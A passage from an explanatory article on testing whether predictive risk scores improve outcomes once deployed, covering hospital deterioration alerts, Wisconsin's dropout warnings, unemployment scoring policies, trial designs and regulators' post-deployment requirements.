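Adjusting for patients' recorded risk removes part of the bias. Perry (2026), in *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*, reports that mortality among high-risk patients at 11 hospitals fell from 23.1% to 18.6% with alerts from Epic's Deterioration Index. These figures imply a 24% reduction in the odds of death, but after adjustment the reduction was 18%. Unrecorded differences could explain some of the remaining reduction.

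### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

People just above and just below a cut-off are easier to compare, because they are in the same hospitals or schools at the same time. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* made this comparison in a hospital and found that the programme significantly reduced escalations in care. Patients' other measured characteristics did not change abruptly at the cut-off, which supports the comparison.

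Wisconsin's education department ran a Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023. It estimated each middle school pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time, using more than 40 features such as test scores, race and family income. It then labelled each pupil low, moderate or high risk. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system with records of about 215,000 eighth-graders.

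The system ranked pupils well, with an AUC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk pupils and fewer than 70% of high-risk ones. But the predicted chances of graduating were too low, especially for White pupils. Among pupils whose actual chance was 80%, the system predicted around 35% for White pupils and around 60% for the others. A school that started with the lowest predictions would therefore have helped White pupils before others with the same actual chance.

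The researchers used the department's cut-offs to test whether the labels improved outcomes. The department added about three points to each pupil's score and labelled the pupil high risk if the result was below 78.5%. A pupil with a score of 75.4% was therefore labelled high risk, and one with 75.6% was labelled moderate risk.

| Change of label | Pupils near the cut-off | Estimated effect on graduation | 95% confidence interval |
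|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |

If the effect were 4.8 points for all of the roughly 7,000 pupils labelled high-risk in each year group, about 340 more of them would graduate. But the interval runs from about 140 fewer graduates to 830 more. Fewer than 1% of the pupils were close enough to this cut-off to help estimate the effect. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 4.8 points, the study would have needed about four times as many pupils near the cut-off, or 16 year groups instead of four.

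The comparison also measures the effect of the label, not of the whole system. Suppose counsellors have time for a fixed number of pupils, and the label only moves their attention from the pupil at 75.6% to the one at 75.4%, who gains as much as the first pupil loses. The analysis would show a benefit at the cut-off, although the total number of graduates had not changed.

The department recommended that schools look at high-risk pupils first. But *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the department did not prescribe how to act on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what schools did. So if the labels had little effect, nobody can tell whether schools did too little or did things that don't work.

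### Whether schools needed individual scores

Perdomo and colleagues also trained two new models, one on all the features and the other only on facts about schools and districts, such as size, budget and average test scores. They looked at the 11% of pupils with the highest predicted risk under each model. In the group chosen with all the features, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% in the group chosen with only school and district data.

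The researchers argue that this difference hardly matters. If extra help adds five percentage points to the chances of any pupil who isn't already almost certain to graduate, it produces the same number of additional graduates in either group.

The argument depends heavily on that assumption. If help instead prevents one dropout in eight, it adds 4.9 points in the first group and 4.0 in the second. But pupils in the second group had better attendance and test scores, so they may respond better to help. Nobody recorded what help pupils got, so the data can't show whether they do.

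School-level targeting also misses pupils who struggle in good schools. But it can direct help that individual scores cannot, such as smaller classes. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts. Juan Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that warnings about whole schools or districts offer "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". Such warnings work in Wisconsin because its districts are highly segregated by income and race, and the researchers caution against assuming they would work in a place like New York City.

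### Giving the model to some staff and not others

In a cluster randomised trial, researchers randomly assign whole groups, such as wards or schools, to use the model or go without it. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam and colleagues call this the best way to show that deploying a model is safe.

Researchers have tested dropout warnings in this way. In a trial with 73 schools and about 38,000 pupils in three Midwestern states, schools with a warning system had slightly less chronic absence after a year than schools without one, but suspensions and low grades did not detectably differ. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results. Neither trial lasted long enough to follow most pupils to graduation.

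A hospital trial had a much better result. *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2025) tested a warning system called CONCERN in 74 units with about 60,000 admissions. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 0.55% of patients in the units with the system died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Patients in the units with the system also had shorter stays.

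The system produces a new risk score every hour based on how often and when nurses assess a patient, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. It doesn't rely mainly on vital signs. Nurses often check a patient more frequently when they sense that something is wrong, and the score makes their concern visible to the whole team. This could create feedback, because a high score may prompt more checks, which then raise the next score. The trial's result includes any such effect, which a test on old records would miss.

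A trial's choice of outcomes can matter as much as its design. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, the trial's protocol, lists unexpected transfers to intensive care among the negative outcomes that the system should reduce. But a warning system may save lives because doctors transfer more patients in time, so deaths are easier to interpret than transfers.

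Randomising whole units has a cost, because patients in the same unit share staff and habits. If each unit has $m$ patients and $\rho$ measures how similar their outcomes are, the trial needs

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

times as many patients as one that randomises individuals. Detecting a fall in mortality from 0.95% to 0.55% would take about 14,600 individually randomised patients for an 80% chance of success. With 810 patients per unit and a $\rho$ of 0.001, a cluster trial needs about 26,000. With a $\rho$ of 0.01, it needs about 133,000, more than twice as many as in the CONCERN trial. Adding units helps more than adding patients to the same units.

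The figures work out to about 42% fewer deaths in the units with CONCERN, while Amusa and colleagues give a reduction of 35.6%. Either would be a very large effect for a warning score, and other systems have had mixed results. A hospital that installs CONCERN has good reason to expect a benefit, but perhaps a smaller one, especially if its nurses record their checks differently.

A hospital group that plans to give the model to every unit can still randomise the order in which units get it. In this design, called a stepped-wedge trial, researchers compare units that already have the model with units that are waiting for it, and allow for changes over time. Amusa and colleagues report that one such trial of a digital early warning score, published in 2024, found no change in intensive care admissions, length of stay or mortality.

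### One unemployment score, two policies

A trial tests a score together with how people act on it, so the result may not hold under a different policy for using the score. Public employment offices, for example, use predictions of long-term unemployment in opposite ways. In Flanders, caseworkers contact the people at highest risk first. Austria's employment service planned to concentrate its support on people with middling job prospects and offer little to those with very good or very bad ones, reasoning that training would make little difference to them.

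The Austrian argument treats a high risk score as evidence that help won't work. Genin and Zezulka point out in *Prediction, Projection and Performativity* that the people at highest risk may be those who got the least effective programmes in the past. If the office then withholds help from them, their continued unemployment will seem to confirm the score.

In *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions*, Zezulka and Genin (2024) simulated both policies with Swiss records from 2003. They estimated how six kinds of programme would change the risk of long-term unemployment for each of 32,148 people. On average, vocational training and computer courses each lowered the risk by about 11 percentage points, while job search and employment programmes raised it by two to three.

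When each person got the most effective programme that still had a place, both policies led to long-term unemployment of 38.6%. With five times as many places, both led to 34.6%. Withholding help from those at highest risk therefore brought no gain in efficiency. It also left a slightly larger gap between women and men:

| Policy | Gap with existing places | Gap with five times as many places |
|---|---|---|
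| Highest risk first (Flanders) | 3.2 points | 0.9 points |
| Middle risk first (Austria) | 3.4 points | 1.2 points |

The gap was 3.9 points in the original data. Under the Flemish policy, it grew to 4.1 points when Zezulka and Genin required the score to satisfy equal opportunity. Under this fairness rule, the score must identify the same share of future long-term unemployed among women as among men. The rule lowered women's estimated risks, so fewer women got places in the effective programmes.

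### Predicting the outcome of each action

The choice of programme mattered more than the choice between the two policies. Giving people the most effective programme available, instead of a random one, lowered long-term unemployment by about 1.5 points with the existing number of places and 3.7 points with five times as many. An ordinary risk score can't support this choice because it gives each person one number, based on whatever help similar people got in the past.

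Suppose an office has 100 places on a computer course and two groups of 100 applicants. In the first group, 60% will stay unemployed without the course and 58% with it. In the second, the figures are 45% and 30%. A risk score ranks the first group higher, but the course would get only two more people in that group into work, compared with 15 more in the second.

Prediction under intervention means estimating a person's outcome separately for each action the decision-maker could take. With these estimates, the cancer centre would have learned that patients with fast-growing tumours benefited most from radiotherapy.

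It can also forecast the effect of a new policy before anyone adopts it. For people of gender $a$, Zezulka and Genin calculate the future rate of an outcome $y$ as

$$P_{\text{post}}(y\mid a)=\sum_{x,d}P_{\text{pre}}(y\mid a,x,d)\,P_{\text{pre}}(x\mid a)\,P_{\text{post}}(d\mid a,x)$$

where $x$ stands for a person's features and $d$ for the programme. The first two terms come from old records, and the last describes the new policy.

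Suppose half the unemployed women in a region lack computer skills. Of these, 60% stay unemployed without a course and 45% with one. For the other women, the figures are 30% and 27%. If a tenth of each group takes the course, 44.1% of all the women stay unemployed. If the office gives the same number of places only to women who lack the skills, a fifth of them can take the course, and the overall rate falls to 43.5%.

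The calculation is valid only under strong assumptions:

- The records must contain everything that influenced both who got which programme and who found work. The Swiss data are unusually good here because they include the caseworkers' own assessments.
- The new policy must not give anyone a programme that similar people never got before.
- The programmes must work as well as they used to for the same kinds of people, and the mix of unemployed people must stay the same.

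The effects could change if, for example, a course helps people mainly by moving them ahead of others who want the same jobs, because training everyone would then achieve little.

Choosing the best programme from noisy estimates also makes the gains look too large. Suppose six programmes all have no effect on a person, and each estimate is typically off by five points. The programme that looks best will appear to lower the risk by about six points. Zezulka and Genin used the same estimates to choose programmes and to calculate the results, and they acknowledge that they didn't account for this uncertainty. The real gain from matching people to programmes is probably smaller than in their simulation.

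Randomised trials remove the need to assume that the records explain why people received different actions, but they have to be large and include detailed data on people's characteristics. A trial needs about four times as many people to detect a five-point difference between the effects in two equal-sized groups as to detect a five-point average effect. Checking the finished model is also harder than checking a risk score, because each person's outcome can be observed under only one of the possible actions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore want cluster trials for these models too.

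### What regulators ask for after deployment

In April 2025, van Amsterdam and colleagues assessed the US Food and Drug Administration's 2021 and 2023 guiding principles and a 2023 reflection paper from the European Medicines Agency. The American principles cover a product's whole life. Developers can describe certain updates during the initial approval and then don't need a new approval for each one. The principles also call for monitoring after deployment to keep the product safe, but they mostly describe monitoring predictive performance.

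The European paper, which covers AI in the life cycle of medicines and not hospital software in general, recommends planned monitoring of predictive performance only. As van Amsterdam and colleagues describe them, none of the three documents requires developers to show that the model improves patient outcomes. A developer could therefore follow all three and still miss harm like that at the cancer centre.

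Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that regulators may sometimes need to require monitoring of patient outcomes and changes in treatment. Such monitoring would usually be a before-and-after comparison, which is prone to bias, so they prefer a cluster trial, or smaller clinical studies if a trial isn't feasible. They leave open how to write these checks into an approval plan. One inexpensive option would be to require hospital groups that introduce a model in stages to randomize the order in which units receive it, since some units have to wait anyway.
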